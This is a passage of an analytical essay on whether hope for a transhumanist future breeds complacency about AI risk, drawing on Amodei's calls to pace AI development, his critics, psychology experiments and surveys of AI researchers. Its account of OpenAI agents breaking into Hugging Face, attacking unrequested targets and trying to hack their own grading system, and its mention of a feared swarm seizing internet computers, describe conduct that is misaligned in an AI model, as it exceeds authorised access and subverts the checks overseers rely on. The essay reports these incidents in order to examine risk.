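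In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz objects that Anthropic is racing to superintelligence in order to race to the top, and so induces other companies to run both races. He thinks this is a bad exchange because he considers even Anthropic's standards woefully inadequate. He adds that, on Amodei's own account, a company in second place can still pull others upward.

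An invented example shows how the premises work together. Suppose the chance of catastrophe is 20 percent if a careless company builds superintelligence and 10 percent if a careful one does. If the careful company stays out, the risk is 20 percent. If it joins and has an even chance of finishing first, the risk falls to 15 percent. But if the extra competition makes both companies hurry, and this adds six points whoever wins, the risk rises to 21 percent and the careful company has made things worse. If its example also persuades the careless company to adopt safeguards worth four points, the risk comes down to 19 percent. Joining the race lowers the risk only when

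(chance of finishing first × safety advantage) + (chance of finishing second × improvement in the rival) > danger added by a faster race.

In the last version the left side is 5 + 2 = 7 points and the right side is 6, so joining helps a little.

This assumes that the careless company will certainly build superintelligence if the careful one stays out. Suppose instead that staying out and campaigning for a worldwide halt had some chance of bringing one about, and that the halt would remove the danger entirely. A one in 20 chance would be enough to match a risk of 19 percent, and a one in four chance would be enough to match 15 percent. So when joining helps only a little, even a small chance of stopping the race is a reason to stay out.

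Amodei rejects a rush between companies but accepts part of the same reasoning between countries, writing that "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first". His argument about countries adds a premise about who would misuse the technology. A reader could agree that a dictatorship with superintelligence would be a disaster and still think a treaty is safer than a race. Amodei also says that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe nobody could build AI safely.

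### Asking for more time

By September 2026 Amodei had decided that careful building was not enough. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) he asks the industry to improve AI models more slowly. He still hopes for cures to most major diseases within five to ten years, and he has personal reasons for impatience. His father died of a disease that became curable a few years later, and he survived a cancer that doctors could not have treated fifty years ago.

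Two developments changed Amodei's mind. First, AI had begun to do much of the work of building the next generation of AI, and he thought progress had sped up drastically since about that summer. Second, a swarm of OpenAI's agents had broken into the AI company Hugging Face. Amodei writes that the agents attacked targets nobody had asked them to attack and tried to hack the system that graded their performance. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm might take over a large share of the computers on the internet and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

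He thinks a slowdown in 2023 would hardly have raised the chance of success, because nobody could have said what to do with the extra time. The models of that period were too weak to deceive people or act on their own, and he compares studying those behaviors in them to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He thinks researchers can learn so much from current models that an extra year or two could "greatly reduce" the risk.

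A delay that short is easy to justify even for someone who counts only people now alive. At the real death rate, waiting two years loses about 1.6 percent of the expected benefit. If the chance of success starts at 90 percent, the wait is worthwhile if it raises that chance by more than about one and a half percentage points. At Bostrom's higher death rate, the increase would have to be a little under five points. Amodei is also not asking anyone to halt progress, so some of the benefits would keep arriving during the delay.

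His plan has three steps. AI companies would give outside evaluators the same kind of access as employees, companies in democratic countries would agree on standards and on limits to the pace of progress, and governments would then seek agreements with authoritarian states. Anthropic committed to the first step and had begun working with such evaluators by November. The Indian Express's *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* reports that he also insists that China must not overtake the United States during a slowdown, and that he supports restrictions on selling advanced chips to China.

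The reactions give some support to his view that a complete stop is infeasible. *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, an essay in the newsletter The Algorithmic Bridge, reports that the heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind backed his proposal. President Trump rejected it, saying "whoever wins AI wins", and the Chinese newspaper Global Times called it an attempt to hold back China's AI. If governments will not accept even a slowdown, they seem even less likely to accept a ban. But these were first responses to one company's plan, which combined an offer of cooperation with export controls.

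Eli Lifland, of the forecasting group AI Futures Project, thinks Amodei asks for too little. *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland 2026) argues that making the risk very small will take many years, and that the United States' lead over China is much shorter than that. Lifland would pause AI research and development as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States is serious, and then try very hard to negotiate an international slowdown. He would resume only if China seemed determined to race regardless, and then as slowly as possible without losing.

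The speed at which safety research reduces risk could explain much of this difference. Halving a 20 percent risk every year would bring it down to 5 percent in two years, while cutting it by a tenth each year would leave it at about 16 percent. Lifland does not think people are a year or two away from knowing with high confidence how to make a superintelligence safe, even with AI helping to do the research.

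### Whether the vision drives the race

Some critics see all these people as part of the same problem. In *The TESCREAL bundle* (2024), the computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres argue that the race to build AGI grew out of a family of overlapping ideologies, including transhumanism, effective altruism (a movement to do the most good possible) and longtermism (the view that the far future should be a key moral priority). They trace these ideas to the twentieth-century eugenics movement. In their view, talk of safety and benefiting humanity helps companies avoid answering for the harm their systems already do.

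The science writer Adam Becker makes a related case in *More Everything Forever* (2025). He thinks the promised futures of superintelligence, immortality and space empires have little scientific support. He argues that believing in them lets technology billionaires present the growth of their companies as a moral duty.

There is evidence that hope draws people into building AI. Amodei says he entered the field because of AI's potential benefits. In 2023 Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, wrote that Yudkowsky had done more than anyone else to accelerate AGI, by getting many people interested in it and helping DeepMind get funding. If Altman is right, someone who spends decades warning about a technology can still speed it up by convincing others how powerful it could be.

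But the same vision also leads people to ask for a halt, so it cannot explain the race on its own. Companies can race for profit and governments for power without caring about life among the stars, and Trump's stated reason for refusing to slow down was about winning. Becker's version of the charge holds up better, since a vision can give people an excuse for what they already wanted to do. But it is a weaker charge, because they might do it without the excuse.

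Tracing an idea to eugenicists does not show that it is false. Even if Becker is right about space, a person could still want AI to cure cancer, or fear that it will kill everyone on Earth. Amodei, at least, shares some of the critics' distaste, and calls it dangerous to treat practical technological goals "in essentially religious terms" or to see companies as shaping the world on their own.

Gebru and Torres also make an argument that does not depend on anyone's intellectual ancestry. Engineers can test a system built for a defined task, such as reading X-rays, because they know what it is supposed to do and where people will use it. They cannot test a system this way if it is supposed to do everything, so Gebru and Torres urge researchers to build systems for defined tasks instead. The Hugging Face incident gives this argument some support, because the agents tried to break into the system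 that was evaluating them. To address the testing problem, Amodei proposes putting independent evaluators inside the companies, where they can examine both how developers train a model and how the finished model behaves.

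## Whether the case refutes the claim that hope breeds complacency

Yudkowsky and Amodei both hope that AI will one day give people very long and very good lives. Amodei has asked AI companies to slow down, and Yudkowsky has asked them to stop. Either example is enough to refute the claim that this hope always makes people complacent.

The case does not refute the claim that hope usually makes people complacent. Suppose 1,000 people share the transhumanist hope, and it makes 700 of them careless. The other 300 may write nearly all the books about the dangers, because careless people have little reason to write any. A reader who knew these people only from those books would conclude that hope makes people careful.

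Showing that most enthusiasts are careless would not settle whether hope breeds complacency, because an even larger share of people without the hope might be careless. The claim is also about causes, so the best evidence comes from experiments in which researchers raise some people's hopes, leave other people's alone, and compare how the two groups judge a danger or act on it.

Bostrom's argument can't replace that evidence. A smoker who enjoys life more has a stronger reason to quit, but that doesn't show that people who enjoy life smoke less. For anyone who accepts its assumptions, the argument does refute the idea that a splendid future makes it reasonable to neglect the danger of losing it. But a critic can accept the whole argument and still think that hope blinds people to that danger, so they won't act on it.

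### Benefits that make a risk look smaller

A new medicine can be both very useful and very dangerous. Yet people tend to think a technology is less risky the more beneficial they think it is. Finucane, Alhakami and colleagues proposed in *The Affect Heuristic in Judgments of Risks and Benefits* (2000) that both judgements come from the same feeling. For example, someone who likes nuclear power would rate its benefits high and its risks low because she likes it, without considering them separately.

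Finucane and colleagues tested this in two experiments. In the first, participants judged risks and benefits under time pressure, which left less opportunity for analysis, and the inverse relationship between the two judgements became stronger. In the second, participants received information intended to make a technology seem more or less attractive. Those told of greater benefits judged the risks to be lower, and those told of greater risks judged the benefits to be lower.

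*Risky Therefore Not Beneficial*, which reports two later replications of the second experiment, gives the original correlation as −0.74, where −1 would mean that one judgement always fell exactly in step as the other rose. Its uncertainty range is wide, from −0.92 to −0.30. But the replications had enough participants to detect the effect reliably, used a stricter analysis, and broadly confirmed the result across three technologies.

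This is the best experimental support for the estimate version of the complacency claim, that hope makes people underestimate the chance of a catastrophe. People who learned that a technology was useful lowered their estimate of its danger, even though they had learned nothing about its safety.

The experiment differs from the transhumanist case in what an accident would destroy. Someone who learns that nuclear power produces cheaper electricity has hardly anything more to lose in a reactor accident. In Bostrom's argument, a catastrophe would destroy the benefit itself, so a greater benefit also means a greater loss. Someone who learns that the future could be ten times better than she had thought still has more reason for caution, unless her estimate of the risk falls to a tenth or less of what it was. The correlation does not show whether people's estimates fall that far, because it measures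 how regularly the two judgements move in opposite directions, not how far they move.

The effect can also mislead pessimists. If hearing about a danger lowers people's opinion of the benefits, someone frightened of AI may dismiss its promised cures without examining them.

### Savouring success and hearing good news

Joy felt calm after reading Drexler because he expected utopia to arrive in due time. Kappes and Oettingen (2011), in *Positive fantasies about idealized futures sap energy*, studied something close to this feeling. In four experiments, they led people to fantasise about a future they wanted and measured their energy through physical and behavioural signs. In the first experiment, people who fantasised positively had less energy than people whose fantasies questioned the desired future. In the next two, they had less energy than people with negative or neutral fantasies.

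Kappes and Oettingen suggest low energy as one reason people who indulge in such fantasies tend to achieve less. In a passage that the British Psychological Society quotes, they predict that a job-seeker who daydreams about success will lack the energy to look for work. They expect fantasies that include obstacles and setbacks to help more.

This supports the effort version of the complacency claim, which says that hope makes people do less about a danger whatever they think of the odds. It applies to some descriptions of a wonderful future more than others. Bostrom's 2002 paper describes the posthuman future mainly by listing ways to lose it, which is much closer to a fantasy with obstacles. Amodei's *Machines of Loving Grace* is mostly about benefits, and a reader who enjoys it passively might end up like Joy.

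Low energy also doesn't explain haste well. A drained person will do less to prevent a catastrophe, but also less to build a superintelligence. The critics who accuse technologists of racing towards utopia are describing energetic people.

Good news about a danger may reduce effort in another way. Growth in global carbon emissions stalled in 2014 for the first time in 40 years. In *A cautionary note about messages of hope*, Hornsey and Fielding (2016) tested whether telling people about such progress would encourage them to do more. In their main experiment, 431 participants read an optimistic, pessimistic or neutral message about how well the world was doing at cutting emissions.

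People who read the optimistic message saw climate change as less of a risk to themselves than people who read the pessimistic one, and felt less distress about it. They were also less motivated to help reduce emissions. Hornsey and Fielding tested whether good news would make people feel more capable of solving the problem, and found that it did not.

Both versions of the complacency claim seem to hold here, since perceived risk and motivation were both lower. But some of the change may be reasonable. If emissions really have stopped growing, the danger is somewhat smaller than it would otherwise have been, and people are right to lower their estimate of it. The comparison group had also just read bad news, so part of the gap may come from that group's alarm rather than the other group's comfort. Finally, the good news was that an existing problem was getting less bad, not that the future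 could be wonderful. News of that kind raises confidence in success without making success more valuable.

### Whether a better future makes extinction seem worse

Parfit predicted that most people would underrate how much worse extinction is than a war that leaves some survivors. In *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019) tested this prediction and then varied what people knew about the future that extinction would prevent.

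In an initial survey of 183 Americans, 78 percent thought human extinction would be bad. The better respondents expected the future to be, the worse they considered extinction, with a correlation of 0.51. People who described themselves as generally optimistic also thought extinction worse, though the correlation was weaker, at 0.32. A survey like this can't show which belief produces the other.

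The main experiment had 1,251 British participants. One group read a plain description of three outcomes: no catastrophe, a catastrophe that kills 80 percent of the world's people, and one that kills everyone. (Schubert and colleagues chose 80 percent instead of Parfit's 99 to make humanity's recovery more believable.) Participants ranked the outcomes. Those who ranked no catastrophe best and extinction worst then said which difference was greater, the one between no catastrophe and 80 percent dying or the one between 80 percent and everyone dying. Someone who picks the second difference considers extinction uniquely bad, because she thinks losing the last fifth of humanity matters more than losing the first four fifths.

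One other group read a version in which the victims were zebras, and a second read one in which the catastrophe left people unable to have children instead of killing them. A third read the plain version with a reminder to consider the long-term consequences, which explained that humanity could recover from the smaller catastrophe and go on to a long future.

The last group read that humanity, if it survived, would live for a very long time in a future "better than today in every conceivable way". There would be no more war, crime or depression, and people would be much happier. They also read that if 80 percent died, the survivors would eventually recover and reach the same future.

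Schubert and colleagues repeated the whole experiment with 855 Americans. They gave only the plain and good-future versions to 196 Oxford students and to 71 people, recruited through effective altruism and existential-risk groups, who regarded reducing existential risk as the most important cause. The table shows the share of each group who considered extinction uniquely bad, among those who ranked the outcomes in the expected order.

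| Version | British public | American public | Oxford students | People who put existential risk first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain description | 23% | 19% | 37% | 86% |
| Zebras | 44% | 35% | not tested | not tested |
| Sterility instead of death | 47% | 29% | not tested | not tested |
| Reminder of long-term consequences | 50% | 39% | not tested | not tested |
| Very long and good future | 77% | 67% | 77% | 95% |

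Parfit was right that most people would disagree with him. Given the plain description, fewer than one in four members of the public thought extinction was much worse than a catastrophe that leaves survivors. Schubert and colleagues think this is partly because people focus on the victims, and nearly as many people die in the smaller catastrophe. When the victims were zebras, more people considered the loss of the species. The sterility version had a similar effect in Britain, but the American result was weak enough to be due to chance.

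A reminder that humanity has a future raised the share of participants who considered extinction uniquely bad by 27 percentage points in Britain and 21 in the United States. The description of a wonderful future raised it by about another 27 points in both countries. If hope simply made people indifferent to catastrophe, the share should have fallen. The effect is slightly smaller if we include the British participants who ranked the outcomes in some other order, but the British share still rises from 19 percent with the plain description to 67 percent with the good future.

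The good-future version differed from the reminder in more than the quality of life. It described a long future for survivors as certain, while the reminder described a long future for humanity only as possible. It was also the only version to mention that extinction would destroy all human knowledge and culture. Some people may have responded to that loss or to the certainty, so the last 27 points do not measure the effect of happiness alone.

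The experiment measured moral judgement, not caution or action. Participants did not have to say how likely a catastrophe was, give money to prevent one, or accept a delay to make one less likely. The catastrophe happens in the story, so they could not underestimate its probability. A person could agree that losing a wonderful future would be terrible, feel sure it will never happen, and do nothing. She would be counted on the cautious side of the table despite having the complacency that critics of hope describe.

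Among people who already put existential risk first, 86 percent considered extinction uniquely bad without prompting. Schubert and colleagues suggest that this judgement may be a key reason why people devote themselves to preventing extinction. But they recruited from groups that often discuss Bostrom's and Parfit's arguments, so members may have joined for some other reason and learned this view afterwards. Only 28 people in this sample answered the plain question after giving the expected ranking.

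### Why a judgement may not change priorities

Later studies give more reason to doubt that moral judgements about extinction turn into priorities. Coleman, Caviola and colleagues (2026), in *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction*, asked 185 Americans whether reducing the risk should be society's highest priority, and 63 percent agreed. But when another 251 Americans ranked it against seven other issues, on average they placed it behind healthcare, poverty, education, homelessness, and law and order, and ahead of only transport and car crashes.

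Most people in these studies did not dismiss extinction as too unlikely to matter. The typical American put the chance of extinction this century at 5 percent, but thought it would have to reach 30 percent before prevention became the top priority. In a sample of 143 people in China, the figures were 15 and 40 percent.

Coleman and colleagues then tried to lower that threshold in an experiment with 1,000 Americans. Half of them first considered a danger that would kill everyone in a city of one million, and said how likely it would have to be to deserve top priority. This made the greater scale of human extinction more obvious, and the typical threshold for extinction fell from 20 to 9.5 percent. But when these participants divided limited resources between extinction and ordinary social problems, they gave extinction no more weight than the control group.

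In another experiment, half of the 568 American participants received 10 to 15 minutes of training in expected value, the method behind Bostrom's argument. They worked through examples such as a volcano that probably won't erupt but could kill thousands of people, and most answered the practice questions correctly. But they gave extinction no higher priority than untrained participants did, and their typical estimate of its probability was lower, at 5 percent instead of 12.

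Participants may have failed to apply what they had learned to extinction, or they may already have been reasoning in roughly the way they were taught. Either way, people can learn the method and still not reach Bostrom's ranking. These experiments did not describe a wonderful future, so they don't show whether hope would have changed anyone's priorities. But they make it risky to infer from Schubert and colleagues' results that people who hear about such a future will protect it.

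### AI researchers who expect a good outcome and allow for disaster

The people who build a technology have more influence over it than the public, and many of them are hopeful. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart et al., 2024) reports a late 2023 survey of 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI venues. Sixty-eight percent thought good outcomes from AI that outperforms humans at every task were more likely than bad ones. Among these net optimists, 48 percent gave at least a 5 percent chance of an extremely bad outcome such as human extinction.

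About a third of all respondents therefore expected things to go well on balance and still saw a serious danger. Pessimists were also divided, with 59 percent of them giving at least a 5 percent chance of an extremely good outcome. The optimists' answers count against the idea that hopeful people can't see the danger, but they don't show that hope has no effect on their estimates. Net optimists by definition give good outcomes more probability than bad ones, so they will tend to report less danger than pessimists even if hope has biased nobody.

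AI Impacts published its next survey in September 2026, using answers collected in December 2024. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) reports that the analysis covered 1,580 researchers. The median estimate of the chance that AI would cause extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power was 10 percent, up from 5 percent a year earlier, and the average was about 18 percent. Just over half the respondents put the chance at 10 percent or more. If net optimists again made up 68 percent, at least 19 percent of respondents would have been optimists who put the chance that high.

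The researchers disagree widely. Hanania notes in *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?* that the 25th percentile estimate was 1 percent and the 75th percentile estimate was 25 percent. He concludes that the field cannot agree on anything.

These researchers had also said which global pace of AI development would make them most optimistic about the next five years. According to Portfolio, 34 percent chose a faster pace, 29 percent the current one and 34 percent a slower one, while 72 percent wanted more research on AI safety. If the same people answered both questions, at least 35 percent of them wanted more safety research without wanting AI to slow down. They want something done, so they are not complacent in that sense, but they prefer protection that involves no delay.

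All these figures should be treated with care. Only about 10 percent of the researchers AI Impacts invited to the latest survey replied, and people at the leading AI companies, whose decisions matter most, were probably underrepresented. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* objects that the framing of the 2023 questions about extinction encourages alarm. AI Impacts has defended its approach in its *FAQ*, which blames misunderstandings for the survey's poor reputation with some readers.

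The wording of the survey question seems to matter. Karanam's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* describes a University College London survey of more than 4,000 AI researchers and concludes that they mostly are not concerned. When these researchers described their main worry in their own words, only 3 percent named existential risk. In the AI Impacts survey, where researchers chose from a list, 46 percent considered a powerful AI with badly chosen goals a cause for substantial or extreme concern, compared with 83 percent for the spread of false information.

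The two surveys used different samples and methods, and their results are compatible. A researcher may put the chance of extinction at 10 percent when asked but rarely think about it otherwise. That would fit the effort version of the complacency claim well, but she might also think false information is more urgent, or see nothing useful she can do about extinction. Neither survey compares the everyday worries of hopeful and unhopeful researchers, so we can't tell whether hope contributes to this pattern.

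A small survey from October 2026, when the dangers were more prominent in the news, shows the same mixture of hope and fear. The publication Cybernews questioned 103 AI researchers, and Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports that 48.5 percent expected AI to have a fairly or very good long-term effect on humanity. But about 64 percent thought it at least somewhat plausible that an AI able to improve itself would pose a major risk to humanity within five years, so more than one in ten must have held both views. Nearly 40 percent wanted to slow the development of the most advanced systems. Sandle (2026), in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, reports that more than half wanted to slow or stop it, apparently in the same survey.

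The American public also seems to combine hope with caution. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* reports a September 2026 poll in which Americans were optimistic about scientific advances from AI but wanted to slow its development without stopping it.

### Whether value and confidence explain the results

If people take more care of the future when they see it as more valuable, and less when they are more confident of success, then experiments that raise value and experiments that raise confidence should have opposite effects. Two of the experiments fit this pattern. When Schubert and colleagues described a more valuable future, more people judged its loss uniquely bad. Hornsey and Fielding's optimistic message made people more confident that a problem was getting better, and they were less motivated to work on it than people who had read bad news.

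Finucane and colleagues found that participants who learned a technology was more valuable also judged it safer. The two kinds of hope are separate in a calculation, but in people's minds one can produce the other. This is the most serious difficulty for anyone who wants to use the distinction to defend transhumanists, because a person who starts out only valuing the future may become overconfident about reaching it.

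The difference in what the researchers measured may explain the conflict better than the difference in the kind of hope. Schubert and colleagues asked how bad a loss would be, while Finucane and colleagues asked how risky a technology was. Someone who reads about a wonderful future might think its loss both worse and less likely, and whether she becomes more careful depends on which change is larger. Neither experiment shows which is larger, since each measured only one.

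Self-described optimists are another awkward case. Schubert and colleagues defined optimistic people as those who look to the future with confidence and mostly expect good things to happen. That is closer to confidence in success than to a belief about its value, yet these people considered extinction worse, not less important. Perhaps they expect a better future and so see more to lose. The positive fantasies that Kappes and Oettingen studied are neither confidence in success nor a belief about its value, because someone can enjoy imagining a success that she considers unlikely. The daydream may reduce her energy without changing any of her beliefs.

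A direct test would vary value and confidence separately. Researchers could tell some participants that AI might bring modest improvements and others that it might bring centuries of healthy life, then describe success as likely to some people in each group and as doubtful to the rest. They could then ask everyone to estimate the danger and state the longest delay they would accept to reduce it. If people who read about the greater benefits accepted a longer delay, that would support the view that a valuable future makes people careful. If they accepted a shorter one because they had lowered their estimate of the danger, that would be strong evidence that hope breeds complacency.

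The test would also have to specify who receives the centuries of healthy life. Participants who expect to live those years themselves might refuse a long delay only because they could die before it ends, which is impatience rather than complacency. If only later generations would benefit, participants would lose nothing themselves by waiting, so refusing to wait would be much harder to excuse.
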